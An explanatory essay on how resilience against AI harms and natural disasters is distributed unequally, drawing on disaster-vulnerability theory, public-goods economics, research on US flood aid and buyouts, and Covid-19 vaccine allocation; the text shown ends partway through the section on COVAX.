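# Who benefits when societies build resilience against AI disruption

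## Resilience, vulnerability and defence against AI harms

Resilience is the ability of a person, organisation or society to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt before the next one. In AI policy, the shocks that worry people include AI-assisted cyberattacks, pathogens designed with the help of AI, and sudden job losses from automation. Governments, AI companies and foundations now pay for defences against all of these, from more secure software to retraining for displaced workers.

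Such defences reach some people sooner than others. A large bank usually has them before a rural clinic, and a rich country before a poor one. Researchers who study floods, earthquakes and famines have argued about that pattern since the 1970s, when geographers began to argue that natural disasters were not natural. Much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from these disaster researchers, and most of the rest comes from economists who study public goods.

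### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers split risk into three parts. A hazard is an event or process that can do harm, such as a flood, a pathogen or an AI-assisted cyberattack. Exposure means the people, systems and assets the hazard can reach. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard hurts those it reaches, given their resources, institutions and position. *Determinants of risk*, a chapter by Cardona, van Aalst and colleagues (2012) for the United Nations' climate science panel, concluded that the severity of a disaster depends strongly on exposure and vulnerability, not only on the physical force of the event.

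*Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, a chapter of *At Risk* by Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, gives a widely used definition of vulnerability: the traits of a person or group, and of their situation, that shape their "capacity to anticipate, cope with, resist and recover from" a natural hazard. The chapter expresses risk as hazard times vulnerability in a "pseudo-equation", R = H × V. H and V aren't measured in units, but multiplying them shows that a disaster requires both. Even a violent storm causes no disaster if the people it hits aren't vulnerable. The formula has no separate term for exposure because it counts only people who are present when the hazard strikes.

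Their best example is landslides, which can wash away houses after heavy rain both in the hills above Los Angeles and in the hillside slums of Rio de Janeiro. The Californian homeowner chose the slope for the view, could pay for engineering that makes a slide less likely, and has insurance, savings and credit to draw on afterwards. The slum dweller lives there because she can't afford to live closer to work, and she often keeps everything she owns, including her tools, in the house that the landslide destroys.

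The same reasoning applies to computers. Imagine two hospitals of equal size that run the same patient-record software. A criminal group uses a language model to write convincing emails to the staff of both, and someone at each hospital clicks a malicious link. The hazard and exposure are identical. The first hospital has divided its network into segments, so the malicious program stops at the billing office. It also keeps offline backups of its records, and a security team restores the lost files in two days. The second hospital has one technician and an undivided network, and its backups are on that network, so the attackers lock them along with everything else. The hospital turns ambulances away for three weeks and then pays the ransom.

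A count of attacks, or of machines running the affected software, would rank these hospitals as equals and leave out the aftermath. Wisner and colleagues include time in their definition because the people who find it hardest to rebuild after one disaster enter the next one weaker. The second hospital has spent its reserve on the ransom and will keep its old servers for another few years.

### Where vulnerability comes from

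Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues devised the pressure-and-release model for questions like why the second hospital had one technician. The model is a diagram that traces a disaster back along a chain of causes. Unsafe conditions, such as a house on an unstable slope, are closest to the disaster. Dynamic pressures come before them and are the economic and social processes that put people in those conditions. The examples in *At Risk* include rapid urban growth, war, foreign debt and the exhaustion of natural resources. Root causes are furthest back and are the long-standing arrangements that determine who holds land, money and power. The hazard presses on people from one side and this chain from the other. "Release" means easing the pressure by reducing vulnerability, since nobody can prevent an earthquake.

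Wisner and colleagues admit that the boundaries between the links are loose. Current urban growth is a dynamic pressure, but Spain's decision in 1521 to build what became Mexico City on a drained lake bed now counts as a root cause.

*Disaster vulnerability in anthropological perspective* (Faas, 2016) traces one case from an unsafe condition back to its historical roots. When the Ecuadorian volcano Tungurahua erupted in 1999, about 21,000 people lived in the high-risk zone, some 16,000 of them in the tourist town of Baños and 5,000 in farming villages on the other flanks. But several of the villages had only one road out, and it crossed the gorges that channel lava and mudflows. This unsafe condition resulted from decades of negligible public investment and a local elite that controlled access to whatever the state did provide. Its earlier roots lay in a colonial economy that had brought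 indigenous labourers to the area in the late sixteenth century and tied their descendants to large estates through debt.

Faas adds that exposure often results from vulnerability, because people who cannot afford a safe place live in a dangerous one. The three-part formula tends to hide this. After the eruptions, the state and a relief organisation built new settlements away from the volcano, on urban plots with no farmland and no other work. Many villagers went back to their fields under the crater to earn a living, and faced threats of eviction from the new houses for doing so.

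For the second hospital, the chain might run from the undivided network back to the years when better-paying firms hired away its engineers, and then to a funding rule that gives hospitals in poor districts less money. A donor who buys the hospital a backup system repairs the unsafe condition. That is worth doing, but if the funding rule doesn't change, the hospital will be short of something else by the next attack.

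In response to critics, Faas asks whether the concept of vulnerability is still useful. They object that measures that work in one place often fail in another, that talk of "the vulnerable" can reduce people to passive victims, and that it can portray whole regions as backward and in permanent need of outside intervention. The last complaint deserves attention wherever rich countries or companies offer protection to poorer ones on terms the poorer ones did not set.

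The geographer Susan Cutter's *Resilience to What? Resilience for Whom?* (2016) observes that research and policy communities attach different meanings to resilience and vulnerability, and that the choice of meaning affects what they measure and do. Baños shows why both questions in the title matter. In 1999, local officials and business owners there were slow to order an evacuation because they feared for the tourist trade. The threat to the town's income was real, but protecting it put residents and visitors in more danger. Anyone who reports that a town, a sector or a country "became more resilient" has assumed answers to Cutter's two questions, usually without stating them. Scholars regularly object to this omission. *What is equitable resilience?*, a review of the literature, begins from the criticism that work on resilience has neglected social vulnerability, equity and power.

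### Adapting to AI that is already in circulation

Most early work on the risks of advanced AI focused on which capabilities developers build, who gets access, and which requests a model refuses. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call these controls capability-modifying interventions and argue that they will become harder to rely on, partly because AI is getting cheaper to develop. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took an estimated $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As prices fall, more and smaller groups can build a given capability, and some of them will leave the safeguards off. Restrictions also limit legitimate uses. For example, removing virology knowledge from a model makes it less useful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists.

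Their complement is societal adaptation, which the paper defines as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability at "a given level of diffusion". Adaptation takes as given how far the capability has spread and changes everything else. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and building sea walls. Road safety is another precedent. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving.

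Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible measures by where they act in a causal chain. Someone develops a capability, it diffuses, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider impact. Adaptation can act at the last three steps. They work through the example of a criminal who automates spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails tailored to each recipient.

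- **Avoid** measures make the harmful use harder or less attractive. A company can keep the names and contact details of its staff out of public view, and a state can make punishment credible.
- **Defend** measures accept that the emails arrive and lower the chance that they succeed. Staff training helps, as do warning tools and a rule that few employees can open the most sensitive files.
- **Remedy** measures accept that the thief got in and limit the damage that follows. For attacks on infrastructure the examples include compensation schemes, backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting a power grid.

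These measures tend to distribute their benefits differently, though the framework does not classify them on that basis. A police force that deters phishing gangs protects potential victims in general, including those who have never heard of phishing. Organisations mostly buy or build their own defences. Remedy depends on having insurance or a government that compensates victims. Two towns with the same policing could receive the same phishing emails and still fare very differently because their defences and access to compensation differ.

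The definition concerns total expected harm across society, so a government that spent its whole budget on the best-equipped hospitals would count as adapting successfully if the money prevented enough harm there. Bernardi and colleagues say that risk assessments should take account of the interests and views of everyone with a stake, but they do not say how to weigh one group's protection against another's. They aimed to help people think of possible measures, and they disclaim any judgement on the merits of those they list.

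They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting through a three-step cycle: identify and assess a risk, find and evaluate responses, then implement one and measure whether it worked. A lack of shared awareness, international coordination or institutional capacity can stall the cycle, and institutional capacity varies widely between countries. One of their recommendations is that governments encourage AI companies to provide defensive systems. This is close to defensive acceleration, the proposal to speed up technologies that favour defence and do not concentrate power.

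The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest survey of existing resilience measures. It drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries. The report uses the wider sense of resilience and groups measures by what they do in a crisis. Against cyberattacks, multi-factor authentication helps an organisation to resist, a segmented network lets it absorb the attack, offline backups let it recover without paying a ransom, and incident reporting helps it to adapt. The first of the two imaginary hospitals had a segmented network and offline backups. For job losses, the equivalents are monitoring which occupations are at risk, unemployment insurance, reskilling programmes and lifelong learning.

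In February 2026 they judged such efforts "uneven and largely untested". Some tools, such as procedures for responding to a security breach, are fairly mature because organisations needed them before AI. Others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against AI-related harm, and a measure that suits one community may fail in another with a different language, income level or infrastructure. So a claim that a group "has protection" often means that it has a measure people expect to work. In many cases, evidence from ordinary cyberattacks and natural disasters makes that expectation reasonable, but it does not show how large the benefit is, let alone how it is divided between rich and poor users.

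Bengio and colleagues also explain why the market will not close the gap on its own. The benefits of resilience are broad but diffuse, so each potential funder has a reason to wait for others to pay, and AI developers bear only part of the potential cost of the harms. The funding they found was small compared with investment in the industry. The UK's AI Security Institute had awarded seed grants worth up to £4 million in total for safeguarding societal systems, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is far larger than those grants, but it covers several causes, including technical work on AI resilience.

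Funding research would not settle who benefits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)*, a list of research goals for making AI safe, ends by conceding that developing better tools for managing risk does little by itself to get them adopted or to spread their benefits fairly.

### How separate efforts add up

Bengio and colleagues recall that after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because roads and railways were still out and airline staff could not get to work. Spending money to clear the runways a day sooner would not have reduced the delays. Whether extra protection for an already well-protected party helps anyone else depends on how the separate efforts combine.

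Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good, whose benefits everyone shares, is the sum of what each person contributes. In the classic treatment, *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule everyone gets the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule everyone gets the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer security and explained them with city walls. The sum rule applies if a wall's strength depends on the builders' combined labour. The weakest-link rule applies if attackers climb over at the lowest point, and the best-shot rule applies if there are several walls, one behind another, and only the highest matters.

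Suppose three countries put efforts of 9, 5 and 1 into some shared protection.

| Rule | Efforts 9, 5, 1 | Strongest adds one (10, 5, 1) | Weakest adds one (9, 5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Best shot | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Under the sum rule, it doesn't matter which country does the extra work. Under best shot, an extra unit adds protection only if it comes from the strongest country. Under weakest link, an extra unit from the strongest country adds nothing, while one from the weakest doubles everyone's protection. If the strongest country has a unit to spare and can transfer it, it therefore does better to spend it there. Anomaly (2009), reviewing a later book on the subject in *Book Review*, concludes more generally that weakest-link goods give every nation a reason to care about the development and stability of all the others.

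The economist Scott Barrett applied the rules to disease in a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cutting greenhouse gas emissions follows the sum rule, because a tonne has the same effect wherever it is emitted. Inventing a vaccine follows the best-shot rule. An American charity funded the research behind both polio vaccines to benefit Americans, and the whole world uses them. Eradicating a disease follows the weakest-link rule, because one country where the virus still circulates can reinfect the rest.

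Best-shot protection reaches weak countries without any effort on their part, but the capable countries that provide it choose which protections get made. A capable country will fund a discovery on its own if its own benefit exceeds the cost, as with polio. No single country meets that condition for diseases that hardly affect rich countries. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only a tenth of the world's research money went to the 90 per cent of the disease burden that falls on the poorest people.

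Weakest-link protection fails in another way. Hirshleifer's result was fairly hopeful. He predicted that people underprovide less under weakest link than under the sum rule, and more under best shot. If the smallest contribution decides the outcome, nobody can contribute less and still get the full benefit, whereas under best shot everyone is tempted to wait for somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction in experiments where people took turns contributing, and behaviour matched it strongly.

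Free riding is only one reason for a low contribution, though. In Varian's model, each participant stops adding effort when more is no longer worthwhile. That point is higher for participants who place more value on a working system and lower for those with higher costs of effort. The participant with the lowest ratio of value to cost determines the security of the whole system. It may care as much as anyone but face higher costs, like the hospital with one technician. Where costs differ, a weakest-link system also becomes less reliable as it grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a participant with very high costs.

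Incentives can fail as well. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* starts from a standard epidemiological result. If one infected person in a wholly susceptible population infects R₀ others on average, transmission stops once the immune share of the population reaches 1 − 1/R₀. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the threshold is roughly 83 per cent. Eradication requires every country to reach it. The last country where the disease survives would pay for the final push but counts only its own gain, although the whole world would benefit. Its neighbours' success has also lowered its own risk of infection, which makes the push look even less worthwhile. Barrett concludes that coordination will sometimes not be enough, and that eradication may need strong international institutions.

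Poor countries can end up paying much of the cost of protection that also benefits rich ones, as happened with smallpox, the only human disease that a campaign has eradicated. According to estimates in Barrett's 2006 chapter, eradication saves the world about $1.35 billion a year. Of that, $350 million goes to industrial countries that had been free of the disease for years and could now stop vaccinating. International assistance was about $100 million in total. The poor countries where smallpox persisted paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders, and the campaign nearly failed for lack of funds.

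Barrett also classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem. Since no country can count on all the others to stop an attack, he expects governments to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccine. This shifts spending from protection that all countries would share to protection that benefits only the country providing it.

Who gets a protection also depends on whether its owner can withhold it and whether one person's use leaves less for others. A pure public good can be neither withheld nor used up, but few defences meet both conditions. Only one person can use a given dose of vaccine, and a government can refuse to export it. The recipe for the vaccine never runs out, but its owner can keep it secret. Anyone can download a published software fix without leaving less for others, but installing it takes technicians' time,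 which is limited. Access to a powerful AI system resembles the recipe because, although computing power is limited, a company that turns a user away is mostly choosing whom to admit.

The best-shot result of 9 for the three countries depends on the strongest one sharing what it makes. If each country keeps its work to itself, they have 9, 5 and 1, and the strongest country's work does not make the weakest any safer.

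The same questions therefore apply to any scheme of protection, whether against hurricanes or AI-assisted attacks. Whom did it protect, and from what? Did protection reach them through a sale, an invitation, a public programme, or the spillover from someone else's effort? Whom did it leave out, and was that because protection was scarce, because someone decided to withhold it, or because they lacked the staff and money to use it? Who spent money on it, and who went on carrying the risk?

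## Hurricane and flood recovery in the United States

Federal disaster relief in the United States dates back to at least 1803, when Congress waived import duties for Portsmouth, New Hampshire, after fires there. In 2015, insurers and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sent $30 billion to areas damaged by weather and geological events. The sociologists Howell and Elliott (2019), who cite both examples in *Damages Done*, found that the gap between richer and poorer households grows faster where disasters do more damage, and faster still where more federal aid arrives.

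A household whose home floods may get help from insurance, a loan or a grant. Most flood insurance comes from the National Flood Insurance Program, which FEMA runs at subsidised prices. It covers up to $250,000 for a house and $100,000 for its contents. Lenders generally require it for a mortgaged house in the 100-year floodplain, where the chance of a flood is at least 1 per cent each year. Few people outside that zone buy it. The uninsured can apply for a disaster loan from the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to homeowners as well as firms. FEMA also gives cash grants, intended for serious needs that people cannot meet in other ways.

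### Wealth in counties with heavy damage

Most research on disasters and inequality compares how different groups recovered from a single catastrophe. Howell and Elliott instead used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968. They studied 3,408 women, one per household, who were interviewed every two years from 1999 to 2013. (The results for men were similar.) Each interview recorded the family's wealth, meaning everything it owned minus its debts. Howell and Elliott added up the property damage from natural hazards in each woman's county and the federal aid the county received. They then compared women who started with the same wealth and were alike in age, education, marital status, type of neighbourhood and other respects.

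| Group | Wealth change, county with $100,000 of damage | Wealth change, county with $10 billion of damage | Difference in wealth, $900 million of aid against $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | +$26,000 | +$126,000 | +$55,000 |
| Black | +$19,000 | −$27,000 | −$82,000 |
| Latino | +$72,000 | −$29,000 | −$65,000 |
| Other, mostly Asian | +$21,000 | −$10,000 | −$51,000 |

The last column compares counties with equal damage. The $10 billion figure is extreme, but Linn County, Iowa, reached about that total by 2013, after a major flood in 2008 and repeated floods afterwards.

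Wealth diverged in the same way by education and home ownership. Where damage was heavier, graduates and homeowners gained more, while renters and people who had left school early fell behind. Each of these gaps remained when Howell and Elliott accounted for the others in a single model, so a black renter who had not finished school faced all three disadvantages. Federal aid also did more for women who were already wealthier.

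Some people gain from living in a county that floods. Howell and Elliott attribute this to the money a disaster brings in, most of which goes to restoring property. An owner may receive an insurance payout and a low-interest loan, and her business may win new customers from the rebuilding. A renter has no house to restore, is more likely to lose her job or have to move, and pays more for whatever housing is left. After Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, the federal government also suspended wage rules for firms with federal contracts, and some of those firms passed the work to subcontractors who paid less.

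Private insurance accounts for little of this. When Howell and Elliott added each family's spending on home and car insurance to the model, families that spent more gained more wealth, but the gaps by race, education and ownership barely changed.

These figures are associations, and the damage or the aid may not have caused all of the divergence. The same storm does more dollar damage in a county with more expensive property. If house prices there were also rising fast, homeowners' wealth would have grown faster than renters' even without a storm. Howell and Elliott controlled for population and for how urban the county was, but not for local house prices. They did check that most of the association came from changes over time in the same woman's life, which rules out fixed differences between people but not a local housing boom. They also had damage figures only for the county, so they didn't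 know whether a woman's own home was hit.

Howell and Elliott took their aid figures from FEMA's records of Public Assistance projects, a programme that mainly reimburses governments for clearing debris and repairing roads and public buildings. The last column of the table is therefore weak evidence about the effects of cheques to households. It may reflect the effect of a large rebuilding effort on local rents, wages and property values.

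### Loans, grants and bankruptcy after Hurricane Harvey

Household aid is easier to study in Houston. Hurricane Harvey stalled over the city in August 2017, dropped up to 50 inches of rain and flooded between a quarter and 30 per cent of the metropolitan area. Billings, Gallagher and Ricketts (2022), in *Let the rich be flooded*, treated the flooding as close to random. Elevation, official flood zones, income, race and credit history together explained no more than 7 per cent of the variation in flood depth between city blocks, compared with about 40 per cent for Katrina. Houston residents on flooded and dry blocks were therefore much alike before the storm, so later differences between them probably come from the flood.

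Billings and colleagues followed the credit records of 108,707 residents from 2015 to 2019 and compared them, block by block, with federal records of who got help. They sorted people and blocks by likely ability to repay a loan, using credit scores, credit card use, neighbourhood income and the minority share of the block.

The SBA approved $2.9 billion in home loans for Hurricane Harvey's victims, while FEMA gave $1.6 billion in grants. The average loan was about $74,500, roughly the cost of damage from one foot of water in a house. The average grant was about $7,300. Most borrowers paid 1.75 per cent interest and had 30 years to repay.

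The SBA charges most borrowers the same low rate regardless of risk, so it limits its losses by turning risky applicants away. In a May 2021 draft, Billings and colleagues found that among homeowners with confirmed damage, those on blocks with low ability to repay were 60 per cent less likely to get a loan, after allowing for the amount of damage and for insurance. Those blocks also received 28 per cent less loan money per dollar of damage.

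The loans are also partly a subsidy, because the SBA expects to get back 87 cents of each dollar it lends. If that holds for the average Harvey loan, the public contributes about $9,700, which is more than the average grant. Taxpayers fund this subsidy, including renters and people whom the SBA refused a loan.

FEMA's grants did not go mostly to people who could not borrow, even though the agency does not check credit scores. Homeowners on the blocks with low ability to repay were 7 per cent less likely to receive a grant, and those who did receive one got $921 less, again after allowing for damage and insurance. Renters on those blocks were also less likely to receive a grant, although those who got one received $186 more. Billings and colleagues took the findings to FEMA in December 2019. Its analysts said they saw the same inequalities in their own, larger data set and could not yet explain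 them.

Paperwork is a likely part of the answer. Billings and colleagues draw on a 2020 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress:

- Applicants whose income was just above a certain cut-off, or who reported being self-employed, had to apply for an SBA loan and be refused before FEMA would consider them for certain grants.
- FEMA's decision letters were unclear, and took the reading level of a student in the last year of high school. Many people took a first refusal as final.
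- Fewer than 5 per cent of those refused appealed, though about a quarter of appeals succeeded.

Press reports also described difficulty proving ownership. Families often pass a house down without registering the new title, especially in low-income and minority neighbourhoods, and FEMA's automatic search of public records then fails to find the owner. None of these rules mentions race, but they favour applicants who have their documents in order and time to contest a decision. FEMA dropped the requirement to apply for a loan first when it overhauled its grant rules in 2024, but the Houston results all predate that change.

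Financial distress followed the same pattern. In the final version of their paper, Billings and colleagues report that flooding raised bankruptcies by 20 per cent among homeowners outside the floodplain who had poor access to credit. The share of their debt that was severely overdue rose by 13 per cent. The 2021 draft put the rise in bankruptcies at 39 per cent for the most heavily flooded blocks, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the comparison used.

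According to the draft, people with good credit on flooded blocks outside the floodplain ended up with less overdue debt than similar people on dry blocks. Since a flood itself should not improve anyone's finances, the most likely explanation is that it gave them access to very cheap credit.

Averages hide these differences. Gallagher and Hartley (2017) found that Katrina had only a modest and short-lived effect on overdue debt and credit scores, and that credit card debt in the worst-flooded group rose temporarily by about $500. Billings and colleagues also found little lasting change in Houston when they pooled everyone. These averages are correct, but a policymaker who read only them would conclude that federal aid had absorbed the financial shock.

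The aid does not explain all of the divergence, because people with savings and good credit would recover faster even without government aid. Billings and colleagues offer some evidence that aid mattered too. Well-off borrowers on flooded blocks took out less of the store credit used for refrigerators and other large purchases, which suggests that SBA loans had replaced it. People's overdue debt also rose less where more of their neighbours had received SBA loans. But this evidence cannot separate the effect of a loan from the effects of the traits that make a borrower creditworthy.

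Insurance seems to have worked better than aid. Inside the floodplain, where mortgage lenders require flood insurance, Billings and colleagues found no significant rise in bankruptcy or overdue debt, even among people with poor credit. The average flood insurance payout in Texas after Harvey was about $121,000, more than sixteen times the average grant. Insurers also do not check whether policyholders could repay the money.

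That comparison has two weaknesses. Far fewer people live inside the floodplain, and the 2021 draft's bankruptcy estimate there was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one outside. The insurance requirement also changes who lives there. Sastry's study of flood-zone mortgages found that compulsory insurance and larger down payments shift buyers in risky areas towards richer people with better credit. Some of the people whom insurance would have protected could not afford a house that required it.

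When homeowners can choose whether to buy flood insurance, the option of defaulting on their mortgage discourages them from buying it, according to *Understanding the Role of Home Equity in Flood Insurance Demand*, a study from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research. An owner who has paid off little of the house has less of her own money to protect and can leave a ruined building to the lender.

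These findings come from one city, Houston, whose economy was growing when the storm hit. Billings and colleagues compared Houston with other large American cities that hurricanes struck between 2000 and 2017 and found it fairly typical, though New Orleans was an outlier. They warn against applying their exact numbers elsewhere, because how generous aid is and the rules for getting it change from one disaster to the next. Recovery may be quite different after rural floods or under other countries' relief systems.

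### Counting losses in well-being

An aid programme that replaces lost property will pay most to people who had the most to lose. That looks fair if a dollar of damage is equally bad for everyone. World Bank economists rejected the assumption in a report on 117 countries. Hallegatte, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues (2017), in *Unbreakable*, define a country's socioeconomic resilience as

resilience = asset losses ÷ well-being losses.

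Asset losses are the value of the buildings, equipment and other property that disasters destroy. Well-being losses are the harm to people's lives, measured in dollars of national consumption. If resilience is 50 per cent, losing $1 of property does as much harm as a $2 cut in national consumption shared perfectly across the population.

A simple example shows why the two kinds of loss differ. Assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of what a person consumes in a year, a common assumption in economics. A 10 per cent rise in consumption then adds the same well-being at any income. For someone who consumes c dollars and loses L of them, the loss of well-being is

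ln(c) − ln(c − L) = ln(c / (c − L)).

On a logarithmic scale, a $1,000 loss is ln(5,000/4,000), or about 0.223, for a person living on $5,000 a year, and ln(50,000/49,000), or about 0.020, for a person living on $50,000. The same loss therefore hurts the poorer person about eleven times as much. For a very small loss the ratio would be ten, like the ratio of their incomes. It is higher here because the poorer person loses a fifth of what she lives on, and each further dollar lost hurts more than the last. The richer person would have to lose $10,000 to be hurt as badly.

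If these two people made up a whole country, its average consumption would be $27,500. One way to convert well-being back into dollars is to use the value of a dollar to someone at that average. If the poorer person loses $1,000 in assets, the well-being loss is about $6,100 and resilience is 16 per cent. If the richer person loses the same amount, the well-being loss is about $560 and resilience is 180 per cent.

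Hallegatte and colleagues' own, more detailed model treats the poorest fifth of each country separately from everyone else and allows for savings, money from relatives abroad and government support after the disaster. They estimate that resilience averages 62 per cent, ranging from 25 per cent in Guatemala to 81 per cent in Denmark. Across the 117 countries, floods, storms, earthquakes and tsunamis destroy $327 billion of assets in an average year, and the harm to well-being is equivalent to losing $520 billion of consumption. The poorest fifth bear 11 per cent of the asset losses but 47 per cent of the well-being losses.

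Measuring losses in well-being instead of assets changes which defences look worthwhile. Suppose every country cut the share of its population exposed to natural hazards by 5 per cent. Protecting only people in the richer four-fifths would save $19 billion of assets a year worldwide, while protecting only people in the poorest fifth would save $7 billion. In well-being, the gains would be $22 billion for protecting the richer group and $40 billion for protecting the poorest. An agency that ranks projects by the damage they prevent will therefore keep choosing to protect the richer group, which is the correct choice by that measure.

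The poor also get less help after disasters, and not only in the United States. After floods and landslides in Nepal in 2011, only 6 per cent of the very poor sought government support, compared with almost 90 per cent of the well-off. Hallegatte and colleagues estimate that better safety nets, access to savings and insurance, and universal early warnings would together be worth $100 billion of consumption a year. Most of that gain would come from helping people cope with their losses rather than from preventing damage to buildings.

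The measure omits deaths, injuries, psychological harm and environmental damage. Its national scores are model estimates, not direct observations. Its well-being formula also sets how much more a dollar counts for a poor person, which is partly a moral judgement. If the formula weighted every dollar equally, the two people in the example would count as suffering equally.

### Buyouts and the people who do not come back

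Some federal money pays for buyouts rather than rebuilding. In a buyout, a local government uses FEMA funds to buy a flood-prone house, demolishes it and keeps the land open. FEMA paid for 43,633 buyouts between 1989 and 2017, according to figures cited in Jowers, Ma and Timmins (2022). Homeowners can pursue one only if their local government has set up a buyout programme, according to WHYY's *Sweeping study raises questions about who benefits from buyouts of flood-prone homes*.

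That condition favours places with capable administrations. The science magazine Eos reported that the counties running buyouts had higher incomes and denser populations on average, which the researchers took as signs of administrative capacity. Within those counties, however, the houses that governments bought were in poorer and more racially diverse neighbourhoods. Elliott and other colleagues found a different pattern after accounting for local flood damage. Whiter counties and neighbourhoods were more likely to gain access to buyout money, but only in the central counties of metropolitan areas, according to a summary of their work, *Flood buyouts disproportionately benefit whitest at-risk neighborhoods in cities* (2020).

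It isn't obvious which of these groups was better off, because a buyout can help people escape danger or push them out of homes they want to keep. Grist reported that Elliott's later research found that people who take buyouts end up in safer homes, especially in large cities with plenty of other housing. But in a four-city survey cited by Jowers and colleagues, about a third of participants said they had felt forced to take part. The price of a cheap house in a flood zone may also not be enough to buy a safe one elsewhere. Government Executive (2023) reported that Elliott has proposed adding stipends so that lower-income households can afford the move.

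A town can benefit from a buyout even if the people who leave do not. The anthropologist David Casagrande (2025), introducing the article *Victims of Resilience*, recalled a mayor who was proud of using buyouts to "get rid of poor people" and believed this had made the town more resilient. The mayor was right in a narrow sense, since residents with higher incomes do recover better from disasters. Casagrande, John Roper and their co-authors use data on the effects of Katrina to argue that a place appears more resilient when its vulnerable residents stay away and richer ones replace them. Casagrande adds that the original residents are probably vulnerable somewhere else.

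A hypothetical town of 1,000 households shows how strong this survivor effect can be. Before a hurricane, 400 households earn $20,000 a year and 600 earn $80,000, for an average of $56,000. If 300 of the poorer households never return after the storm, average income among those who remain is about $71,400, a rise of more than a quarter, and the share of poorer households falls from 40 per cent to 14. This would look like an impressive recovery in the town's statistics, even though nobody there earns more than before.

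Billings and colleagues cite an estimate that 47 per cent of the adults who lived in New Orleans before Katrina were living outside the area a year later. Statistics about the city in 2006 therefore describe a different group of people from those for 2004, and part of any change between the two years comes from who was absent.

Researchers can avoid the error by following people instead of places. Billings and colleagues assigned each person to the block where they lived before Harvey and kept that assignment even if they moved. Howell and Elliott followed women from county to county. But their sample includes only women surveyed in both 1999 and 2013, so it would leave out a family that lost its home and stopped answering the interviewers' calls.

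## Covid-19 vaccines and the Pandemic Agreement

In early 2021, no government could have bought enough Covid-19 vaccine for the whole world, because factories had not yet made it. Aid for Houston's flooded households was different, because Congress could have increased it by voting more money. The discovery of the vaccines was a best-shot success, but doses were scarce, and the manufacturers and governments that controlled them could withhold them.

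Health workers gave the first dose outside a clinical trial on 8 December 2020. About four months later, they had given more than 700 million. According to World Health Organization figures cited in *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*, 87 per cent of those doses went to high-income and upper-middle-income countries, and 0.2 per cent went to low-income ones. One person in four in rich countries had received a dose, compared with about one in 500 in poor countries.

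### How the queue formed

Governments started competing for doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. In an advance purchase agreement, a government commits to buying a set number of doses of a vaccine still in development. The manufacturer can then expand production early, and the government gets a place near the front of the queue. Any candidate might fail, so governments that could afford it ordered from several firms. *More Pain, More Gain!*, a study of the drug industry's role in the vaccine gap, counts at least 45 such agreements before 2021. The United States and the United Kingdom had nine each, Canada eight and the European Union seven. When several vaccines succeeded, these buyers had reserved enough doses to vaccinate their populations several times over.

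Each country had good reason to hedge this way, but later buyers had to wait behind orders that early buyers turned out not to need. Rich countries reserved 83 per cent of Pfizer and BioNTech's doses and 73 per cent of Moderna's, according to *Understanding the challenges to COVID-19 vaccines and treatment options*.

Contracts did not guarantee early delivery, even to rich countries. By June 2021, Israel had vaccinated 60 per cent of its people and the United Kingdom 49 per cent, but Canada had vaccinated only 31 per cent despite its eight agreements. *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world* reports that Australia had relied on a narrow range of vaccine types and ran short for the first half of the year.

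Delivery also depended on the government of the country where the vaccines were made. COVAX, the international scheme for buying and sharing vaccines, expected nearly three-quarters of its first supplies from one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government stopped exports, and COVAX lost 90 million expected doses. By the middle of the year, COVAX was supposed to have sent African countries 66 million doses, but only 18.2 million had arrived, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*.

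India was a lower-middle-income country in the middle of a disaster, not a rich one hoarding a surplus, and the doses it kept raised its vaccination rates. The people who lost out lived in countries that depended on the same factory and had no other supplier.

More factories would have eased the shortage. In October 2020, India and South Africa began campaigning to waive intellectual property rights on Covid-19 vaccines, and more than 100 countries eventually supported them. *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX* reports that COVAX took no firm position, which some of its critics regarded as self-defeating. A waiver would have given other firms permission to make the vaccines, but they would still have needed the know-how and a suitable plant, so it is hard to say how many extra doses they could have made in 2021.

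### What COVAX promised and delivered

WHO launched COVAX in April 2020 with Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. The scheme was meant to act as a single large buyer of vaccines. Countries that could afford it would pay for their own doses, while donors paid for those of 92 poorer countries through a fund called the Advance Market Commitment. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, including enough to vaccinate 20 per cent of the population in the poorer countries.

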